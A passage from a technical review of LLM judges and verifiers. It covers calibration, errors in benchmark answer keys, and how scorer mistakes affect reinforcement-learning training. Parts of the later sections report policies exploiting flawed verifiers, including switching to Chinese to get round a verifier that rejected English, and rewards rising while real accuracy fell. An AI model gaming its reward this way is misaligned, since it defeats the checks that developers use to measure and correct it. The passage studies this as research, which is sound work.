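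Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used a linear probe to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. They recorded the activations (internal numbers) of one middle layer at the last token of the judge's output, then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers using the Brier score as the loss. They trained each probe on 4,000 labeled examples and tested eight judges.

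On JudgeBench, which was not part of the training data, the probes had a lower ECE than the judges' stated confidence for all eight judges, though one improvement was negligible. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.077. But the probe scored a right verdict by this judge above a wrong one only 58% of the time, so its scores were reasonable on average but did not identify many of the mistakes.

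On the easier RewardBench, the probes did worse than stated confidence for all eight judges. Most of the judges were right about 90% of the time, so their high stated confidence happened to be appropriate, and the more cautious probes were underconfident. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial judges, and a developer may have to fit a new probe whenever the judge changes.

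| Repair | What it corrects | Oracle labels in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over option orders | A preference for one position | None |
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities that are too extreme | A small sample, since there is one constant to fit |
| Platt scaling | Probabilities that are too extreme, too high or too low | 100 to 1,024 |
| Retraining the last layer | Errors that vary with the question and policy | Answers to 500 questions |
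| Linear probe | Confidence in the judge's own verdict | 4,000 |

Combining several judges can also improve accuracy and calibration without new labels. Tian and colleagues gave one model the other judges' verdicts, confidence ratings and explanations. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. But with GPT-4o, ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.44, so a developer would still need labels to find out which model works well.

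### Calibration during training

These tests use fixed sets of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore measured calibration throughout training. They were testing a scorer built by their employer, FuturixAI. They used one small policy (Qwen3-1.7B), one subject (mathematics), and one run for each reward.

The scorer has a trained output layer that gives a probability for each option without generating text. The comparison judge used the token probabilities of the same 27-billion-parameter backbone, with the same prompt, averaging and calibration labels. The researchers calibrated both on 1,024 answers from other models, then froze them. They checked the scores of all 25,600 answers in each run against reference answers that neither the scorer nor the judge had received.

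FuturixAI's scorer had an expected calibration error of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the other judge. Both gave probabilities that were too low on average. FuturixAI's scorer stayed between 4 and 6 points too low throughout the 100 training steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to inflate its scores.

Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. Training with FuturixAI's scorer raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, and training with the other judge raised it to 75.5%. The difference between the two results is within the margin of error. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so better probabilities could make little difference.

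The scorer became overconfident when the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The scorer's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right, and ECE rose to 0.11. Although its probabilities were too high on average, they exceeded the 0.5 threshold for only 65% of the right answers. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, and one trained on the same problems with the answer key reached 75.3%, a difference that was also within the margin of error.

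A change in the base rate could account for much of this overconfidence. About 36% of the calibration answers were right. Suppose an answer's correctly calibrated probability in that sample is 0.5. If right and wrong answers keep the same features but only 17% of answers are right, that probability should fall to about 0.27, but the frozen correction would still give 0.5. A rise in the base rate would have the opposite effect, which may be why the scorer was underconfident on the full problem set, where the policy did much better. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labeled answers to hard problems.

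### Calibrated to the oracle

Every calibration figure above compares a probability with the oracle's labels, whether those come from an answer key or from human preferences. If a scorer gives 0.9 to each of 100 answers and the oracle accepts 90 of them, the measured gap is zero. But if 10 of the accepted answers are wrong, and so are the 10 that the oracle rejected, the true rate is 0.8 and the scorer is overconfident by 10 points. Collecting more labels from the same oracle would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise, and recalibrating on them would leave the 10-point error in place. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its calibration method inherits the limitations of the human preference labels it uses.

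## What is assumed when the oracle is trusted

Agreement rates and calibration errors are only as good as the oracle behind them, yet researchers rarely state what they assume about it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) is an exception. Its AI agents learn from a one-bit warning after each dangerous action, and Gallego states the idealized assumptions that the source of these warnings matches the designer's true objective, responds immediately and is not an adversary.

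More often the assumption is part of an instruction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote a grading prompt for model judges in *LIBRA* in which the reference answer "should be treated as authoritative". They used it widely to label answers for a test set and for training their own scorers.

They had a good reason to write it this way. General reasoning models that rated the test answers without a reference were only 74% to 79% accurate. With the reference, three such models disagreed on an average of just 0.148% of the answers to one group of problems. A judge free to overrule the reference would bring back some of the mistakes the reference prevents. But the low disagreement shows only that the three models compare answers in the same way. If a reference is wrong, all three will reject the right answer, and a scorer trained on their labels will learn to reject it too.

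Trust in an oracle rests on five premises:

1. The oracle's verdicts are correct.
2. Each question has one settled answer.
3. The oracle is able to judge the questions.
4. The model that answers does not influence the verdict.
5. The recorded verdict or reference is what the oracle meant.

### Correct verdicts

Developers need a fixed standard to compare models, and experts are usually the best source of one. A few random mistakes do little harm, because they lower the scores of all reasonably good models by similar amounts and mostly leave the ranking unchanged. This is a fair description of school mathematics, where Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of problems contain breaking errors.

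Experts make more mistakes on harder questions, and these mistakes lower the best models' scores the most, because those models are the most likely to have answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of graduate-level questions written by experts, includes one about the angles between four stars. It asks for the value of $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, and the reference answer is $-\sqrt2$. The value can't be negative, because a cosine is never greater than 1. The physicist who reviewed the question for Ansari and colleagues found that the question writer had the right algebra but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. The correct value is $2-\sqrt2$, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had given.

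Other errors look more like mistaken beliefs. One question in the benchmark UGPhysics is whether a lightly damped particle can ever return to equilibrium sooner than a critically damped one, and the reference answer is no. The reviewer pointed out that critical damping gives the fastest return without overshooting, which isn't necessarily the fastest return possible. Anyone who had learned the rule without the condition about overshooting could approve this answer when proofreading it.

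### One settled answer

Question writers can do a lot to make this premise true. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. Many of the natural answers were formulas, which can be written in different ways. To avoid using a model judge, which they saw as an extra source of error, they added numerical values to these problems so that each answer became a number or a short list of numbers. Even so, an automated analysis after the final runs found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the answer key now allows for the conventions the models used.

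An unstated convention can greatly change the answer to a problem. One problem in CritPt, another research-level physics benchmark, requires the lowest energy of a magnetic model to three decimal places but does not include the energy formula. Physicists use two conventions for the spins in such a model, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model has to apply written rules to a case. It found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels in one of them, PolicyGuardBench. That benchmark's stricter test set has 60 such groups, so any scorer that always gives the same output for the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the labels. The conflicts don't show which labels are wrong. The inputs are summaries, which may have left out details that distinguished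 the cases.

Physicians often disagree when they mark medical answers. For the benchmark HealthBench, two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) scores each physician against the others using macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts and averages the results. The physicians reached 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement. When two raters accept answers equally often, Cohen's kappa is twice the macro F1 minus one, so 0.672 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, roughly a third of the way from chance to full agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports better agreement between two physicians who marked 911 items, with a macro F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512.

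If two experts give opposite verdicts on a question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If the question has no settled answer, neither has to be wrong. The disagreement rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

Model graders now agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. On the HealthBench judgments, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against individual physicians, slightly above the 0.672 physicians scored against each other. A model can score higher by being more accurate. If each physician is right on 80% of yes/no items and their errors are independent, two physicians agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of items, while a model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%. But a model that had learned mistakes common among physicians could also beat 68%, so the higher score doesn't make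 Gemma the better judge. The order was reversed on 52 cases that *JHealthBench-L* shares with HealthBench, where physicians scored 0.728 against each other and model graders working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against them.

Developers can defend training on labels that may be wrong, because the errors partly cancel out over many examples. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, accept this for pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality, but argue that the same pairs make poor test questions because a benchmark counts every label as correct.

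### An oracle able to judge

Checking work is often easier than doing it. Gallego argues that a reviewer can flag a dangerous action without being able to explain the danger or say what the agent should have done instead. In one of Gallego's test environments, pushing a box is harmful only in certain directions, and a person could notice the harm without working out the rule.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study human oversight of AI, offer a stronger defence of trusting the oracle on questions about human values. They argue that people are by definition the source of information about what people value. A reader of their post objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. The reader added that if an AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers replied that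 the claim was about the source of the information, not how easy it is to obtain, and that somebody would still have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate. Both sides agree that individual verdicts are unreliable, but they disagree about whether to improve the verdicts or to have the AI learn values in a way that allows for the inconsistency.

Neither defence helps much with a long calculation, where the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values and checking can take as long as solving. Bridgers and colleagues themselves expect AI output to become harder for people to verify as tasks become more complex. In *TheoPhysEval*, the oracles were specialists who had contributed the problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6-Astra's answers wrong. They went back to the specialists, who found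 subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case the model's answer matched the corrected solution. With web search, the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

These were probably the best available judges of those problems. They found their errors because a model had given a different answer. If the model had been too weak to solve the problems, the wrong references would have stayed in place.

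### No influence from the answerer

An expert who reads a model's answer may find it persuasive even when it is wrong. The answer cannot influence a reference written before any model attempts the question, which is a good argument for using answer keys instead of live expert verdicts.

The protection ends when someone revises the key. In *TheoPhysEval*, specialists rechecked their solutions because of what a model had written. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, most reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review along with the reference. Hiding the answers would have weakened the audits, because a correct derivation is one of the best ways to expose a wrong reference. But reviewers would also have seen any convincing mistake the model made.

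Land and Bikel describe a case in which this probably happened, with a model as the oracle. They asked GPT-5.4 to decide whether benchmark labels were correct and showed it the arguments of several strong models. They checked the top cases by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes agreed with the models that supported the label on questions that had no single best answer.

### A faithful record

Recording a verdict is mechanical, so developers can test that step and easily correct any mistakes they find. But expert knowledge often reaches the answer key through a program, and nobody reads every result. The benchmark RuleArena Tax uses a program to compute its reference answers. One instruction on its tax form is to subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the result is −\$1,090, and the program carried the negative number forward instead of entering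 zero. The reference answer became a refund of \$387, although the correct result under the form is a tax bill of \$703.

The benchmark's developers evidently knew the rule, because another of their programs applies it. Xiao and Cai restored the missing zero, which changed 27 of the 300 references, and rescored the same answers from three models. The number accepted rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. The gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four.

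Scoring code can also produce a wrong verdict even when the oracle's reference answer is correct. LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, includes 96 tax questions whose scorer deletes decimal points, so it reads \$259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Xiao and Cai corrected this and a second fault in how the scorer handled zero. The scorer accepted eight or nine answers from each of the three models before the corrections and 87 to 91 after them.

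Errors also spread when developers build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found mistakes from the school mathematics set GSM8K and the general knowledge set MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks, whose developers had assumed the original labels were correct.

### How a wrong oracle distorts measurement

Suppose an oracle gives the right verdict on a share $o$ of answers, a scorer does so on a share $s$, and their errors are independent. With yes/no verdicts, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

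$$A = o\,s + (1-o)(1-s)$$

If the oracle is right 90% of the time and the scorer is right 95% of the time, they agree on $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$ of the answers. A developer who assumed the oracle was always right would report the scorer's accuracy as 86% instead of 95%. The table compares this scorer with three others.

| Scorer | Agreement with the oracle | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
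| Copies the oracle, mistakes included | 100% | 90% |
| Always right | 90% | 100% |
| Right 95% of the time, independent errors | 86% | 95% |
| Right 90% of the time, independent errors | 82% | 90% |

A developer who chose the scorer that agrees most with the oracle would pick the copy over the scorer that is always right. The copy and the scorer in the last row are equally accurate, but their agreement with the oracle differs by 18 points.

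A developer who knew $o$ and was sure that the scorer's errors were independent of the oracle's could recover the true accuracy from $s=(A-1+o)/(2o-1)$. Here that gives $(0.86-0.1)/0.8=0.95$. Without independence, a scorer that agrees with this oracle 86% of the time could have a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%. Independence is hard to justify for a scorer trained on the oracle's labels, and doubtful even for a separate model, which may have learned from the same textbooks as the expert.

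Oracle errors can distort a scorer's measured specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, much more than its overall agreement with the oracle. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 answers are right and the oracle errs on 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The oracle then rejects 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones. A perfect scorer agrees with the oracle on 90% of all answers, but its measured specificity is only 50% because it accepts the 90 right answers that the oracle rejected. If the policy producing the answers improves until 980 are right, the oracle rejects 98 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Most of its rejections are then mistakes, and the perfect scorer's measured specificity drops to 16%.

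### The audit of six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Judging by published scores, the best models still seemed to struggle with advanced physics, which didn't match the experience of physicists who used them. The team had faculty members and graduate researchers examine the apparent failures on six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote new questions for CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics).

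To save work on the three public-source sets and HLE-Physics, reviewers checked only the questions on which the original graders had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts on PHYBench and HLE-Physics and one on the other two. This left 250 of the 502 questions to review, and nobody reviewed the 252 on which the graders had accepted an answer. Reviewers classed each rejection as a benchmark error if the question or its reference was defective, a grader error if both were sound but the grader had rejected a correct answer, or a model error if the answer was wrong.

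| Question set | Rejections reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the three public-source sets, the model was at fault in four of 152 cases, and the other 148 were benchmark or grader errors. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based graders. On HLE-Physics, almost all the errors were in the questions and references.

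For the last two sets, reviewers instead examined questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly, covering all 50 in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt. They found benchmark errors in 30 of the CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of the CritPt questions. CritPt's official references aren't public, so the reviewers solved its problems themselves.

The reviewers were fallible too. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejections and chose different categories for 56 of them (28.6%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those 56, they disagreed only about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader. They disagreed about whether the model was at fault in the other 22, or 11% of the 196. Even if every disputed case had been a model error, the large majority of the rejections would still not have been the model's fault. The AI-written preliminary reviews are a bigger concern,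 because they could have pushed both reviewers toward the same mistake.

Ansari and colleagues then scored GPT-5.6-Sol again after removing the defective questions or, for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, repairing most of them. Its average accuracy on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The scores before and after cover different questions, so comparing them requires care. The last column below gives the highest score that removing questions could have produced alone, assuming all the credit in the original score came from questions that were kept.

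| Question set | Questions, before and after | Score before | Score after | Highest from removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 17.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 41.9% |

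Removal could account for the whole rise on HLE-Physics and UGPhysics. The new scores can still be valid, since a question with a wrong reference answer shouldn't count against a model. But the team chose the 86 questions it removed from HLE-Physics from those the model had failed, and kept any defective questions the model had passed. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly, so they were not simply the ones it couldn't do.

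On the other four sets, the rise must have come mainly from better grading or repaired questions. CritPt is the clearest example. The model's answers to the 56 questions the reviewers examined scored 82.6% with the reviewers' references and a different grader, before any questions were repaired. Most of the gap therefore came from the evaluation, not the wording of the questions. On CMT-Benchmark, the grader stayed the same, and the gain came from corrected references and added assumptions. Some of those assumptions may have made the questions easier, although the reviewers added them only to make each answer unique.

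### Audits in other fields

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard database query language. A benchmark supplies a reference query for each question, and a grader usually checks whether the model's query returns the same rows. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that experts found annotation errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, two widely used benchmarks.

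In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026), who work at a company that builds such systems, give a much lower figure for BIRD. They had GPT-5.4 examine 1,534 of BIRD's questions, and it judged 10.5% of the references wrong. The two results don't measure quite the same thing, because Jin and colleagues relied on experts and counted errors in the annotations generally, while a model that is shown the reference may miss mistakes it would make itself.

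Venkat and Anjali also show how much the choice of oracle matters. They scored the same GPT-5.1 answers in three ways. Exact comparison with the reference results marked 54.2% correct. Using GPT-5.4 as the oracle marked 72.9% correct, and 82.6% after they had to rebuild the labeling prompt. Each labeling left out a few unclear cases, but that explains little of the difference. Two people checked ten answers from a second benchmark and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them, but ten answers are too few to show which figure is closest to the truth.

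Land and Bikel searched benchmarks that test scorers for labels that the strongest models reject. Normally, more capable models are more likely to match the label. Using item response theory, a method from the design of examinations for people, they fitted a curve to the answers of 114 models on each question and flagged the question if the chance of matching the label fell as ability rose. They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, and GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these to have a wrong label or no single best answer.

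They then checked which models agreed with the flagged labels. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It behaves somewhat like the copying scorer in the calculation above, matching the oracle where the oracle is probably wrong. Land and Bikel suggest that its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or tuned it too closely to them. They can't test this because the training data isn't public.

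### What audits of disagreements miss

Most of these audits began with cases where a model and the answer key disagreed. If both make the same mistake, the grader accepts the answer and nobody looks at it again. An audit of rejected answers can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it, unless someone also reviews the accepted answers.

CMT-Benchmark gives some idea of how much an audit of rejected answers leaves out, because experts reviewed all 50 of its questions and found 30 defective. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 61%, but the 20 sound questions could have contributed at most 40 points. At least 21 points, about a third of its accepted answers, therefore came from defective questions. Many of those answers may have been right under the reading that the question's author intended, but an audit of rejections would not have examined them. In HLE-Physics, nobody examined the 104 questions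 on which the grader had accepted an answer.

A model and an expert could plausibly make the same mistake even when an answer is hard to guess. On one four-dimensional problem in *TheoPhysEval*, two models used formulas for five dimensions from a published paper without making the necessary changes. An expert in a hurry could do the same. Some of the experts also used AI tools to solve their problems, so a model's mistake could have entered the reference.

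Land and Bikel's method misses some wrong labels in a similar way. Before fitting their curves, they removed 1,685 questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer, mostly the one on the label. If one of those labels is wrong and every model agrees with it, the method can't find it. GPT-5.4 also found a wrong label or no single best answer in 3% of the questions that the method had not flagged. That is roughly 550 questions, compared with about 700 of the flagged ones, so disagreement led them to little more than half of the problems that GPT-5.4 could detect.

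Disagreement with a label can also be a false alarm. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged questions on which most models rejected the label. An automated verifier that could search for evidence checked 998 of these questions. It confirmed an error in 23.8% and judged 65.4% to be false alarms. In the physics audit, by contrast, 95% of the rejections were due to benchmark or grader errors.

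The strength of the models may explain part of the difference. Suppose 10% of the labels on a set of yes/no questions are wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the labels, it disagrees with 9.5% of all labels because the label is wrong and with 4.5% because the model is wrong, so the label is wrong in 68% of the disagreements. If the model is right only 60% of the time, those figures are 6% and 36%, and the label is wrong in only 14% of the disagreements. The two audits also covered different subjects, and human experts made the decisions in only one of them.

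Neither percentage is an error rate for a whole benchmark. Berriche and colleagues say this about their own percentage, and Xiao and Cai say the same about the cases they selected. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of the benchmark's questions, including those on which the model and the label agree.

Even then, checking final answers isn't always enough. Xiao and Cai describe a tax case in DeonticBench in which Alice supports her father, Bob, and each qualifies for a \$2,000 exemption. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out. The total is still \$4,000, so the tax is correct and every comparison of answers succeeds. The program would give the wrong tax for someone with no dependents, and its developers released it for use in training other models.

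## What happens when a model is trained on a scorer that makes mistakes

This section assumes that the oracle is always right and only the scorer makes mistakes. A policy trained on such a scorer may learn more slowly, stop improving too early or get worse. The scorer's error rates don't determine which of these happens, because two scorers with the same rates can make very different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi therefore classify errors by their structure.

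| Error structure | Example | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The verifier reverses one verdict in ten, whatever the answer contains | Slower learning |
| Systematic, but out of the policy's reach | A test suite misses a bug that the policy rarely writes | Little effect, or a gradual loss of accuracy |
| Exploitable | The verifier accepts wrong answers that have a feature the policy can learn to produce | A plateau or collapse |

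The effect of a scorer's mistakes depends on the model being trained as well as on the scorer. A stronger model can exploit a fault that a weaker one never triggers.

### Random errors

Take a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3. A right answer gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and a wrong answer gets it with probability 0.1. The expected reward is therefore $0.1 + 0.6\,r^*$, or in general

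$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})\,r^* = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates and $J$ is Youden's index, here 0.6.

In the earlier example, a perfect verifier gives the two right answers in a group of eight rewards 0.75 above the group's average and the six wrong ones rewards 0.25 below it. The imperfect verifier also accepts $2\times0.7+6\times0.1=2$ answers on average, so the average reward is still 0.25. But a right answer's expected reward is now only 0.45 above the average, and a wrong answer's is 0.15 below. Both differences are 0.6 times their former size. Subtracting the average removes the false positive rate, which raises every answer's expected reward equally, and leaves $J$ as the scale of the learning signal.

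Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this calculation to a whole training run. They study GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that also divides each difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. If $b$ is the share of right answers to a question and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the simplest version of their model is

$$\frac{db}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

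Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning. If $J$ is positive, the share of right answers rises toward 1. If $J$ is zero, the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and if $J$ is negative, it falls toward 0. As long as $J$ is positive, noise affects only how quickly the share approaches 1, and halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps required. The exception is a policy that never produces a right answer, because training then has no right answers to reinforce.

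To test how a scorer's mistakes affect training, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversed the verdicts of the unit tests. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
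| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results changed direction at zero, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results don't show that those runs would eventually have caught up.

Differences in $\sigma$ may explain why the two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 also ended at different levels. When 12.8% of answers are right, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 if the verifier makes only false negatives and 0.44 if it makes only false positives. The signal is proportional to $J/\sigma$, so it starts out more than twice as strong with false negatives. For a policy that is nearly always right, the same formula predicts a stronger signal with false positives, so this experiment doesn't show that false positives are always more harmful.

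Many developers penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$, so a noisy verifier lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi describe one study that used such a penalty and a fixed training length. Random errors caused a drop of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise.

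Models also differ in ways that $J$ doesn't capture. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though $J$ was higher, at 0.4.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about imperfect verifiers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. Their main measure was the share of tests the model's programs passed on 90 other problems. When the model was trained with accurate tests, that share rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 near the end.

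In the next experiment, each time a question came up, every test result for its whole group of answers was inverted with a chosen probability. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one point of 0.890. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially only at 40% and above. A smaller experiment on graduate-level science questions gave 0.600 with accurate rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups inverted. If these results hold generally, developers can get most of the benefit of training from a verifier that is often wrong. However, the loss at 20% could be more than one point, since the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points.

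In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier evidence for this kind of tolerance was unsound. One well-known experiment had used the supposedly wrong labels mentioned earlier, 16.4% of which were correct. Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 mathematics problems, whose wrong reference answers came from the same model. Compared with training on correct references, this lowered the model's accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another competition.

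That was no better than training with a reward for just putting the answer in a box. Even 10% wrong references caused a loss of 1.5 points, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the references were wrong, five algorithms that might have compensated for bad labels, including one given the true error rates, failed to do so. Zhu and Kang found losses of 5.7 to 12.1 points from real human mistakes in text-to-SQL references, though in that case the oracle itself was wrong.

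Much of the conflict disappears when $J$ is calculated for each question separately. Plesner and colleagues drew a new random number each time a question came up, so with 20% of groups inverted, $J$ was 0.6 on every question and the errors tended to cancel over repeated visits. A wrong reference produces the same error every time because it rejects every right answer, which makes sensitivity on that question zero. If 30% of the policy's wrong answers match the reference, specificity is 0.7 and $J$ is −0.3. With one such question in ten and perfect references for the rest, the average $J$ would be 0.87. That looks excellent, but the policy would still be learning wrong answers to a tenth of the questions.

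References made from a model's own mistakes are especially harmful because the model already tends to give those answers. During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones. After training on the wrong references, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both could make several attempts.

Inverting whole groups is also a mild form of random noise. With probability $p$ it reverses the entire comparison between answers, and otherwise the comparison stays exactly right, so the expected signal is $1-2p$ times the original. Reversing individual verdicts damages many more groups. At a 10% rate, only 43% of groups of eight would have no errors. A single reversed verdict in a group of eight right answers also creates a strong signal against a right answer, where a perfect verifier would give no signal. Inverting that whole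 group has no effect, because all eight answers still have the same reward. In the Python experiment, reversing a tenth of all whole-program results individually lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while inverting a tenth of the groups lowered it only to 0.891.

Plesner and colleagues' experiments with model verifiers also limit which verifiers can be considered "good enough". They replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with accurate tests. With the smaller verifier, the policy's score later fell to 0.652 while the verifier's rewards kept rising. Both verifiers recognized more than 90% of the passing results, so the smaller one's main weakness was predicting passes for tests that would fail. Each result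 comes from one run.

Some systematic errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak test suites that accept some wrong programs but still have a positive $J$. In three model families, training did not make these wrongly accepted programs more common, and in one family they became slightly rarer. The errors can still make progress look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi report that weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

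Some researchers advise developers to avoid false positives above all, while others advise them to maximize $J$. The theory does not explain the worst result in Zhu and Kang's experiments, which came from using random numbers as references. Few answers match a random number, so $J$ is close to zero and accuracy should barely change, but accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

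The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A training gain is weak evidence that a scorer is accurate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained on correct ones. Researchers dispute why random rewards helped. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) point to memorized test answers, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) to changes in how varied the model's answers are, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) to useful behavior that the model could already produce before training.

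### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added particular errors to an otherwise perfect verifier and compared the results. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps on adding and subtracting decimal numbers, where a program can always determine the true answer. With the perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

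Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed the policy, which fell behind at first but eventually reached a similar accuracy. This was true even when the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at the start included almost all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a policy can't get around false negatives this way if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, because it then receives no useful signal there.

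In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops below the level that training with a perfect verifier would reach. One verifier accepted answers that were only close to the right number. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly all the policy's wrong answers. Every answer in a group then got the same reward, and learning stalled.

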